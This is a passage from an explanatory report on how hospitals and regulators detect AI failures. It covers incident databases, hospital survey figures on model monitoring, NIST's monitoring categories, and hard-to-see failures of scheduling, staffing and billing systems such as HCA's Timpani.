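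The event categories can also mislead. Two reports are categorized as deaths, but in one the family clarified that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated the device was involved. In another report, an injury was attributed to a heart-scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer later traced the error to a human analyst. A product with few reports can still be risky. A remote monitoring platform had only two, both about emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

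The main failures that incident reports miss are those that no single case reveals. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The device is clearly miscalibrated, but no individual prediction is a malfunction, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of disease may still be healthy. Drift is equally hard to report, because each additional error looks like an ordinary one.

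Studies differ on how many incident reports there are for AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices, while Ren and colleagues found reports for 52 of 903. The studies covered different devices and periods, but relevant reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI, so researchers had to screen records by hand. Automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace manual screening.

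Ren and colleagues also searched for safety notices, in which manufacturers tell European users about corrective actions. They found neither a notice nor an FDA report for 826 of the 903 devices. These included 22 of the study's 43 recalled devices. Either the problems with those 22 came to light in some other way, or the search missed the reports, which is possible because it relied on device and manufacturer names. For another 18 devices, at least one record was coded "insufficient information", and nine of these were recalled.

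### Who must report, and about which tools

US law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities that use medical devices to report certain events to the FDA. Individual clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. The requirement does not cover administrative and documentation tools outside the FDA's authority, so nobody has to tell the FDA when an AI scribe of this kind invents a diagnosis or a billing model miscodes claims.

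In the European Union, device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) lists the records that the Act's logging rule implies for medical AI: model versions, inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' overrides. The nurse's report lacked these facts. The Act will also require providers to monitor how their systems perform in use.

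Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices only from August 2027, so they are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, lets the European Commission limit some of them where device law gives equivalent protection.

Administrative tools again mostly fall outside these rules. Khan and Saeed would treat software that moves a scan up the radiologist's list because it suspects disease as a possible medical device, but not a dashboard that shows how many scans the department completes. This is their interpretation of an unsettled boundary, and the Commission had not yet issued its final guidance on high-risk systems.

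Great Britain's post-market surveillance regulations for medical devices have been in force since June 2025. They require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Clinicians and patients can report problems through the agency's voluntary Yellow Card scheme.

Voluntary schemes can accept a wider range of failures. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on responsible AI. One of its seven elements is voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. According to Joyce and colleagues, these events include unsafe recommendations and declining performance, so the guidance covers drift, which the FDA's system does not. Hospitals are not required to follow the guidance.

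On August 25, 2026, ECRI announced that it had extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI. The network, which dates from 1972, is free and confidential. It takes reports of suspected AI errors in clinical or operational use, whether or not the errors reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

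| Channel | What it takes | Who must report | Operational systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety system | Events that harmed a patient or could have | Staff, under hospital policy | Only if the failure could harm a patient |
| FDA database | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause them | Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices | Only if the system is a medical device |
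| British and EU device reporting | Serious incidents | Manufacturers | Only if the system is a medical device |
| ECRI's network | Suspected AI errors, including those caught in time | Nobody | Yes |

ECRI's network is therefore the only channel in the table that would clearly accept a report about a faulty staffing forecast. It may not receive any, though, because someone who notices a badly staffed shift would have to suspect the software and then fill in a voluntary form.

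### Counts without a denominator

It is tempting to compare AI systems by the number of reports about them. The number depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported.

To calculate a failure rate from incident reports, a hospital needs to know how many times the tool was used and what share of its failures staff report. Incident databases usually contain neither figure. The table illustrates the problem with two hypothetical tools.

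| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 20 | 5 |
| Uses in a year | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 uses | 1 | 10 |
| Share of failures reported | 1% | 50% |
| Actual failures | 2,000 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.2% |

Tool A fails five times as often as Tool B, but its users rarely report a failure. The hospital receives four times as many reports about Tool A, yet Tool B looks ten times as bad when the hospital divides the number of reports by use.

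Duke's dashboards normalise counts of issues and safety events, which helps account for differences in use, but they cannot correct for unreported failures. If training raises the share of Tool A's failures that staff report from 1 to 5 percent, its reports will rise from 20 to 100 a year while its failure rate stays the same. A hospital that mistakes this increase for a decline in safety might switch off the tool just as staff become better at reporting problems.

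Without labels, the VA could not count the failures of its chat tools, and the inspector general found no means to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work.

The number of reports in the FDA's database is an uncertain measure of how many events occurred. For 552 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, manufacturers were eligible to group some malfunctions into summary reports, so one report can represent several events. Babic and colleagues also warn that the products with the most reports may just be those whose manufacturers report most diligently.

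A registry that collects results routinely would avoid some of these problems. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry run by the American College of Radiology that automatically receives outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations. The College uses the data to report back to each organisation and look for wider trends. Such a registry can count successes as well as failures because its data do not depend on someone noticing a failure and filing a complaint.

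ECRI may help to build something similar. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. He also said that ECRI had begun to receive AI reports through its network, which will keep accepting reports on operational tools. The contract concerns AI-enabled medical devices, so it presumably won't cover most of those tools.

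## Surveys and interviews: how many hospitals look for failures

Most of the monitoring described so far took place at large academic centres that published their work. Surveys also reach ordinary hospitals. The main one in the United States is the American Hospital Association (AHA) annual information technology survey, which produced two widely quoted figures. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61 percent evaluated their AI models locally, and 58.1 percent monitored them after implementation in 2024. Both figures include looser checks than a reader might assume.

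### Where the two figures come from

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey in which 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated the models for accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias.

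*Leveraging AI to reduce operational healthcare costs* (Wong, Nallamothu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 61 percent as the share of US hospitals that did any local evaluation before deployment. But the AHA did not ask when hospitals evaluated their models, so the 61 percent could include a hospital that first checked a model two years after launch. "Any" also seems to be wrong, because *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government analysis of the same survey, found that 63 percent had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 80 percent had evaluated at least a few.

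*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 58.1 percent figure, and Chang and colleagues found the same rate. In 2024 the AHA invited the chief executive of every US hospital to take part in its survey and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, answer it. About half of the non-federal acute care hospitals (2,253) responded. The monitoring rate covers the 1,587 of them that used predictive AI.

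The AHA asked these hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated for accuracy, evaluated for bias, and put through "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", in each case using local data. The table shows the 2024 answers. The "none" column is what remains after subtracting the other answers from the total. This assumes that Chang and colleagues kept "don't know" in the denominator, as their notes imply.

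| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | about 3% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | about 5% | 21% |
| After implementation | 58% | 20% | about 3% | 18% |

The last row can yield two quite different figures. Huang and colleagues report the 58 percent that monitored all or most of their models. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) gives 79 percent, which also counts hospitals that monitored only a few.

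Hardly any hospitals said that they did no monitoring. Respondents who didn't report some monitoring usually answered "don't know", even though their hospitals considered them the best informed people to ask. Another department may have been monitoring the models without telling the IT chief. But an IT chief who doesn't know whether anyone monitors a model is unlikely to hear promptly when it fails.

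Huang and colleagues found that hospitals that did not respond to the survey were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses therefore give extra weight to responding hospitals that resemble the ones that did not respond. But if, among similar hospitals, those that monitor their models were more willing to answer questions about it, the true rates are lower than the weighted estimates.

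### Size and resources

Chang and colleagues also give the 2024 rates by type of hospital.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Of those, monitor all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 62% |
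| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in a system is 24 points, twice the gap between the smallest and largest hospitals. These comparisons are unadjusted, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. Money probably matters too, since Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models locally. So were system members and hospitals that developed their own models.

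Nong's team also suggested reasons a hospital might skip evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The hospitals themselves did not give these reasons.

The 81 percent figure for for-profit hospitals may reflect far fewer independent answers than the 222 such hospitals in the sample. Their rates of evaluation for accuracy and bias are almost identical, at about 83 percent each, and both were 85 percent in 2023. Other hospitals evaluate for bias much less often than for accuracy. One explanation is that the head offices of a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

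Large hospitals that use predictive AI are more likely than small ones to report monitoring most of it, but large hospitals are also more likely to use it. Among large hospitals, 96 percent use predictive AI, and 35 percent of those did not report monitoring most of it. That is about 34 percent of all large hospitals, compared with about 28 percent of all small hospitals. Patients at large hospitals are therefore no less likely to be treated somewhere with unmonitored models.

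### What a "yes" can mean

When asked how many of its models it has evaluated, a hospital that checked each one once, a month after launch, could truthfully answer "all", and so could a hospital with automatic alarms that run every night. The first hospital would miss any failure that began in the second month.

Periodic checks seem to be much more common than continuous ones. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews instead of automated dashboards. This finding is based on the collective experience of a working group of leaders from several healthcare organisations, not a count, but it is consistent with the cost of the systems at Mayo and Vanderbilt.

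Even a careful evaluation can use the wrong metric. IHI describes a model that predicted which patients with heart failure would return to hospital. Its AUROC was above the usual threshold for acceptable performance, but the oversight committee asked about the patients it flagged as high-risk and learned that most were not readmitted. If only one or two of every ten flagged patients are readmitted, the care team will soon ignore the flags. A hospital that had checked only the AUROC could still have told the AHA that it had evaluated the model for accuracy.

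The respondent may also not know about every model the hospital uses. Suppose an IT chief knows of 20 models and the hospital monitors 15 of them, so the correct answer appears to be "most". If departments have bought another 20 that nobody monitors, the hospital monitors 15 of 40, and the correct answer is "some".

Huang and colleagues found some evidence of such gaps in knowledge. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 percent in 2023 to 16.8 percent in 2024. Hospital staff are unlikely to have lost this much knowledge in a year, so the jump may have more to do with who filled in the survey, or with how a few large systems answered. Either way, many of the people who answered questions about monitoring in 2024 did not know who had developed the models.

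### Generative AI since 2024

The monitoring figures are for predictive models and date from a time when far fewer hospitals used generative AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed data from 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey and found that 77 percent used generative AI, up from 32 percent a year earlier, and 69 percent used predictive AI. AI scribes were the most common application, used by 73 percent of hospitals. The study covers adoption and the source of the tools, but not how many hospitals monitor them.

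Later surveys should give more detail. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks each hospital for what share of its AI tools it has information on development and testing, and for what share it makes that information available to users. The association's 2026 survey (American Hospital Association, 2026) asks about evaluation separately for predictive and generative AI, and adds agentic AI, which completes tasks such as scheduling on its own.

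The 2026 form also asks whether hospitals routinely use particular tools, including a sepsis algorithm and one that flags bleeding on head scans. An IT chief can answer this more reliably than a question about the share of all models. The AHA could likewise make its monitoring question more reliable by asking when someone last checked the sepsis algorithm.

### Who is responsible

In 2024 the AHA also asked who was accountable for evaluating models. Chang and colleagues report that 66 percent of hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60 percent named department leaders, and 41 percent named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group, and 3 percent named nobody.

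This can be true even if, as Owens and colleagues described, no profession had claimed the work of monitoring. A committee that meets every three months may be accountable for a model while nobody has the job of checking its outputs day to day. The AHA's question about who was accountable for evaluation doesn't establish who does the work or who may switch a model off.

Chang and colleagues compare shared accountability to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. This works if each group has a separate task. If a hospital lists four groups as accountable without giving them separate tasks, each may assume that another is checking.

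Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health-system IT leaders now design a way to turn off an AI tool before launching it, according to *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). The few leaders who speak to the trade press are probably ahead of the average hospital, and the AHA did not ask about shut-off arrangements in 2024.

In a spring 2025 survey of health-system finance chiefs, 70 percent said they had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41 percent in 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. A process for approving purchases would count as governance, so this rise is weak evidence that more hospitals would notice a failure.

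### NIST's monitoring categories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected practitioners' accounts of why monitoring is difficult. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring. The workshops covered all sectors, so the hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

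| Category | Question | Example of a failure in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A sepsis model misses more cases than it used to |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure provide a consistent service? | Scores stop arriving after a server restarts |
| Human factors | Is it clear to its users, and are its outputs good? | Doctors sign drafted notes without reading them |
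| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Hidden text in a referral letter alters a summary |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | A chat tool keeps patient data for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | A model used in many hospitals directs care away from one group |

(NIST's "operational" monitoring concerns servers and networks. It applies to a sepsis model as much as to scheduling software.)

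The AHA's questions on accuracy and bias mostly concern functionality, so a hospital could answer "all" to both without ever checking whether doctors read the notes they sign. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at NIST's workshops than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

Participants described several obstacles that would prevent detection altogether. One was "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices. Another participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Others described obstacles to making a detected failure known. They said that it was unclear what to do with an anomaly once someone had found it, and that organisations had little incentive to report incidents.

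The participants' remarks are anonymous, and Rao and colleagues do not say how many came from healthcare. The remarks explain how monitoring can break down, but they cannot show how often this happens in hospitals.

### Dependence on vendors

Most hospitals buy at least some of their AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 74 percent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their EHR vendor. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85 percent used tools from other outside developers and 29 percent had developed some themselves. Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model, for example by writing prompts for it. Such a hospital still depends on the vendor to tell it when the underlying model changes.

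Participants in NIST's workshops described the same dependence. They struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature before turning it on. They also could not see what outside applications did with their data.

Hospital leaders report similar difficulties, though the evidence is weaker. Advisory Board (2025) describes a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a commercial firm. In it, 80 percent said that vendors' AI claims were hard to verify without formal governance, but the statement was worded in a way that encourages agreement. The survey's budget figures are more informative. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2 percent of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8 percent for large health systems and 2.3 percent for small hospitals.

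Hospitals that rely more on vendors tend to check their models less. In 2024, 23 percent of independent hospitals with predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, compared with 55 percent of hospitals in a system, and the independent hospitals were much less likely to monitor most of their models. Independent hospitals most need vendors to look for failures and report them, because they have few other ways to learn of them.

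None of the published rates separate clinical from operational systems. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51 to 67 percent. IHI recommends much less rigorous monitoring for a scheduling tool than for a model that guides the treatment of very sick patients. That is reasonable when the budget is small, but a hospital that monitors eight clinical models and ignores two for billing and scheduling would still report to the AHA that it monitors "most" of its models.

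## Scheduling, staffing, billing and bed management: are failures harder to see?

Most of the evidence on how hospitals discover AI failures comes from clinical systems. Wong and colleagues point out in their review of operational AI that clinical tools have had research funding and FDA oversight, while results from operational tools are rarely published. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) found so few studies of AI for radiology billing that it rated this use as still at the feasibility stage. Yet 61 percent of US hospitals with predictive AI already used it for billing in 2024.

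The lack of reports could mean that operational systems seldom fail, or that their failures are harder to see. There are seven common reasons to expect the second, each with some evidence and some exceptions.

### A no-show model that double-books patients

A no-show model estimates each patient's chance of missing an appointment. If the chance is high, the clinic books a second patient into the same slot. If both patients come, one of them waits.

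Imagine a clinic with 1,000 half-hour slots a month. The model flags 200 patients, giving each a 50 percent chance of not coming, and the clinic fills their slots a second time from its waiting list. Everyone from the waiting list attends, as do 700 of the 800 patients the model did not flag. If the predictions are right, 100 flagged patients also attend. That puts two patients in 100 of the slots, and in each of those one patient waits 30 minutes. (This ignores knock-on delays to later patients, which would make the waits longer.)

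Now suppose half of the flagged patients live in a district with unreliable bus service. The service improves, and only 10 percent of these patients miss their appointments, but the model still predicts 50 percent from their past records. Of these 100 patients, 90 now come instead of 50.

| | On the dashboard? | No model | Model correct | Model wrong about one district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients seen | Yes | 800 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
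| Slots used | Yes | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Average wait | Yes | 0 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Patients who wait 30 minutes | No | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| Flagged patients who miss their appointment | No | – | 50% | 30% |

The model has become less accurate, but the clinic's main measure, the number of patients seen, has risen. The average wait is only a minute longer. The clinic has 40 more visits than slots, so its clinicians work 20 extra hours that month, but a manager would naturally attribute the extra hours to demand.

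Only flagged patients and the people who share their slots wait. If the two patients in a shared slot are equally likely to be seen first, a flagged patient who attends waits 15 minutes on average. Someone from the district who waits half an hour sees a busy clinic and has no reason to suspect that a prediction caused the delay.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They showed that combining predictions of missed appointments with efficient scheduling made Black patients wait longer than others.

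The imaginary clinic already has the data it needs to find its failure. It records who attends, so by evening it can check every prediction made for that day. If flagged patients from the district really had a 50 percent risk of missing their appointments, at least nine out of ten would attend only about once in 100 times. A chart of the share of all flagged patients who miss appointments would also show the fall from 50 to 30 percent, and a breakdown by district would help explain it.

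The clinic should also check whether patients who waited come back. If long waits put them off, they will miss their next appointments, and the model's predictions will start to come true.

### Who checks the output

A computer system at a Nevada hospital flagged a new patient for sepsis, and the protocol required the nurse, Adam Hart, to give her a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. According to Euronews (2025), Hart examined her further and realised that she was on dialysis, which makes a large dose of fluid risky. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* adds that she was elderly and had dangerously low blood pressure, so the flag had some basis. It took a trained person at the bedside to recognise that the standard response did not suit her.

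A staffing plan may get no such check. HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed the scheduling system Timpani with the software company Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises an investigation by Wired, which found that HCA had introduced Timpani at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit its schedules at first, but that problem shifts now go to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without direct communication. HCA says that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions.

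*AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), opens with a similar problem. A fictional nurse, a composite of real ones, works a shift she had asked not to work, after failing all week to find anyone who could override the scheduling system.

The report is based on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), from the Chinese news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui). Nurses said Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff.

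This testimony comes from one side of a dispute. All the participants belonged to the union National Nurses United, and Wells and Park take the nurses' side, arguing that the "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert integration of AI into healthcare" puts workers and patients at risk. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. HCA objects that the opinions of 16 union members are not a measure of how well the software works, and says the software has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. Wired's investigation adds limited independent support, because the nurses it quotes by name are leaders of the same union or its affiliates.

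HCA's own accounts are more favourable. In HCA Healthcare's magazine, a nurse coordinator in Tennessee says that Timpani makes schedules easier to adjust. KFF's *AI at Scale* (2026), an interview with HCA's chief transformation officer, Michael Schlosser, describes the company as testing AI carefully and involving nurses from the beginning.

Timpani's alleged failures are disputed, but they were of a kind that nurses could see. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, said that she had requested 50 particular shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time. A nurse knows which days she asked to have off, so she can spot this kind of error more easily than a doctor skimming an AI's draft can spot a mistake in it. If Retzloff's account is accurate, nurses detected the problem easily but had trouble raising it because the people who could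 change a schedule were in another state.

Hospitals can also have professionals check operational outputs. *Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework* (Bellini, Calabrò et al., 2025) describes weekly meetings at the university hospital in Parma, Italy, where surgeons and anaesthetists validate the operating theatre plan. People currently draw up that plan, but the same meetings could review one made by an AI. Checks are harder to arrange for outputs that nobody reads one by one, such as thousands of bills.

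### The schedule that nobody ran

A sepsis prediction usually turns out right or wrong, but a staffing plan can't be checked the same way because nobody knows how the shift would have gone under a different plan. If a system assigns five nurses to a ward and a patient falls, a sixth nurse might have prevented the fall, made no difference, or been needed more on another ward.

Billing failures are hard to see because experts disagree about the right answer. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues report that human coders, who turn medical notes into billing codes, are accurate between 50 and 98 percent of the time, depending on their experience and the complexity of the case. They also describe a test of automatic coding on 200 reports of head and spine scans. The neuroradiologists' agreement with one another ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital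 that judged the software against one such expert would count some of the expert's idiosyncrasies as software errors.

Many operational systems, however, make predictions that are easier to check than clinical ones. Cleveland Clinic describes a command centre, also built with Palantir, that helps with questions such as how many open beds the hospital needs. If a model forecasts that 40 patients will need a bed tomorrow, staff can check by counting them tomorrow. They can check a predicted operating time as soon as the operation ends. By contrast, a confirmed sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days in Kopanitsa's study.

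Acting on a prediction can distort these labels too. If managers postpone operations because the hospital is forecast to be full, the beds stay free and the forecast looks wrong. The same problem arises when a sepsis alert prompts successful treatment, and in both cases the hospital needs to record what it did in response.

Some operational outputs are also plainly right or wrong from the start. Rayus Radiology, a US imaging chain, received complaints in 2026 about a scheduling tool built on Palantir's software. Internal documents viewed by Wired describe cases in which the tool linked requests to the wrong patient, listed tests that did not match the doctor's order, or made up personal details. Rayus says the broad characterisations do not fairly reflect its processes and safeguards. Staff can check such an output against the doctor's order without knowing how a different schedule would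 have worked.

When it matters how another schedule would have performed, a hospital can estimate it. Parma's new scheduling model, BLOC-OP, is not yet in use. The project team plans to compare it with the current system on how fully it uses the theatres, how long sessions last, and how many patients go to intensive care unexpectedly. Fuller theatres would be a poor result if more patients unexpectedly needed intensive care. The comparison will rely partly on estimates of surgical and recovery times, so it could favour the schedule that suits those estimates. Alternating the two schedules from week to week would give stronger evidence.

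### Small harms to many people

HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses to work, on average, on 1 percent of the days they have asked to take off. Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri, told Wired that within a year of Timpani's arrival, essentially every nurse at their facility had been assigned to work on a day they had asked to take off. These statements could both be true, although they sound incompatible.

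Suppose that a nurse requests eight days off a month, or 96 a year, and that each has a 1 percent chance of becoming a working day. The chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.99^96 ≈ 62 percent.

If the rate at Barker's facility was 3 percent, the chance would be about 95 percent, which is close to "every nurse". An executive who looks at the average correctly sees that the system grants nearly every request and has no reason to complain, while a nurse who had to delay a long-planned doctor's appointment does.

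A patient who waits an extra half hour, or an insurer that pays a few dollars too much for one visit, has little reason to investigate. The total harm across many such cases can still be large, but no one will see it unless someone adds them up.

Allocation systems can also concentrate harm in one group, and then people may notice within hours. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to choose which staff would receive its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that only seven of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors in training) were on the list. Many of them treated COVID-19 patients, while some senior staff who worked from home had been selected ahead of them.

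*This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors* (Guo and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes how this happened. The algorithm awarded points for factors including age, job and the spread of infection in a person's workplace. Residents were mostly young, and they had no fixed location to enter because they rotate between departments. The algorithm was a hand-written formula, not a machine-learning model, but a learned model could make the same mistake if residents' locations were missing from its data.

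The residents protested almost at once, and Stanford's leaders apologised and promised to revise the plan. Several things made the failure easy to see. Stanford allocated the doses all at once, the loss was serious, and the residents were a close-knit group who could count how many of them were on the list. They also learned that Stanford had used an algorithm to choose who got the doses. If Stanford had sent out individual invitations over several months, each resident might have assumed that their turn was coming.

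### Demand and staff shortages as explanations

Hospitals had late appointments, full wards and too few nurses long before they bought AI, so when an operational AI system fails, the resulting problem rarely looks new. According to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* in Becker's Hospital Review, HCA developed its scheduling platform to ease workforce shortages and improve retention. If a ward is then two nurses short on a Sunday, managers can easily blame the workforce shortage rather than the software.

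Wells and Park dispute that the United States has a nurse shortage and argue that hospitals understaff wards to cut costs. A short-staffed shift could result from a real shortage, cost-cutting or a bad algorithm, so counting such shifts cannot settle the argument.

Retzloff told Wired that on some recent shifts she was the only experienced nurse among five. According to Bot Mutiny, the sickest patients had to wait while she helped her colleagues with milder cases. If one of those delays had harmed a patient, the incident report would probably have described a heavy workload. Nothing in the patient's record would have linked the harm to the schedule, which had been fixed weeks earlier.

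HCA's staged introduction of Timpani could help distinguish between these explanations. Early in the partnership, HCA planned to add five hospitals in August and reach 40 by the following March. If the software causes short-staffed shifts, they should become more common at each hospital after it arrives, compared with hospitals still waiting for it. A general staff shortage would make them more common at both.

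That comparison requires old schedules and the data behind them. In July 2026 Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company, alleging that it had fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She also alleges that HCA routinely deleted the data Timpani used to build schedules, so no one could audit how well it worked. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired published its report. If this allegation is true, any failures of Timpani would be hard to see because HCA deleted the data, not because scheduling failures are inherently hard to detect.

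Staff can also blame software for problems it did not cause. "No one is happy with Timpani," Retzloff told Wired. Once staff dislike a system and know its name, they may blame it for a shift that would have been short of nurses under any schedule. Clinical failures are also easy to attribute to other causes. When Epic's sepsis alerts rose sharply in 2020, it was at least possible that the remaining patients were sicker.

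### Success measured in money or throughput

Managers usually buy operational AI to save time or money, so they measure those results. In a paper published in July 2026, Schlosser wrote that Timpani had greatly reduced the hours managers spend on scheduling, lowered HCA's reliance on expensive contract nurses and increased retention. He also wrote that more than 98 percent of schedules include a mix of skill and experience.

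The last figure is the most relevant to patients, but it still allows many bad shifts. If one schedule covers one shift on one ward, a hospital with 20 wards and two shifts a day produces 14,600 schedules a year, and two percent of those is 292. Retention is also a useful measure, since unhappy nurses may leave, but it changes slowly and depends on what other employers offer.

The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports similar concerns about call centres at the health system Kaiser Permanente, where nurses say monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. Seven current and former nurses said anyone who spends more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faces criticism, according to KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026). A shorter call can mean that the nurse worked efficiently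 or that she left out a question, and staff cannot tell which from call times alone.

Revenue can be reported instead of performance, as with Stanford's transfer automation, which had a revenue estimate but no performance figure. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues describe software that finds patients who are overdue for a follow-up scan, and the result they cite is recovered revenue for a radiology department. The department earns money from each patient the software finds, but it would not notice a loss from missing a patient, even one who may have a growing tumour.

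The best-documented failure of this kind involved an algorithm for allocating extra care that used cost as a proxy for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, which the hospital used to allocate places in a programme for people with complex needs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider whether their patients above the 55th would benefit.

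The algorithm predicted future costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it did what it was designed to do. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

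The doctors' judgment corrected only a small part of the gap. Each doctor saw some patients who got extra help and some who did not, and no single case was obviously wrong. The researchers could see the pattern because they could combine the scores with the patients' race and health records. They then worked with the developer and found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent. The data needed to find and reduce the failure already existed, but a team that monitored only the accuracy of the cost predictions could have missed it for years.

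### Billing software and the payer's view

Who has a reason to look for a billing error depends on whether it lowers or raises the hospital's revenue. If software chooses codes that pay too little, finance staff will want to know why the hospital is losing money, but if the codes pay too much, the software appears to be a success because revenue rises.

Insurers have the opposite incentive, and each receives bills from many hospitals. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of US insurers, estimates that hospitals' AI-assisted coding helped add $942 million to its plans' costs from 2023 to 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. The American Hospital Association says the analysis lacks context. Both organisations have a financial interest in the dispute.

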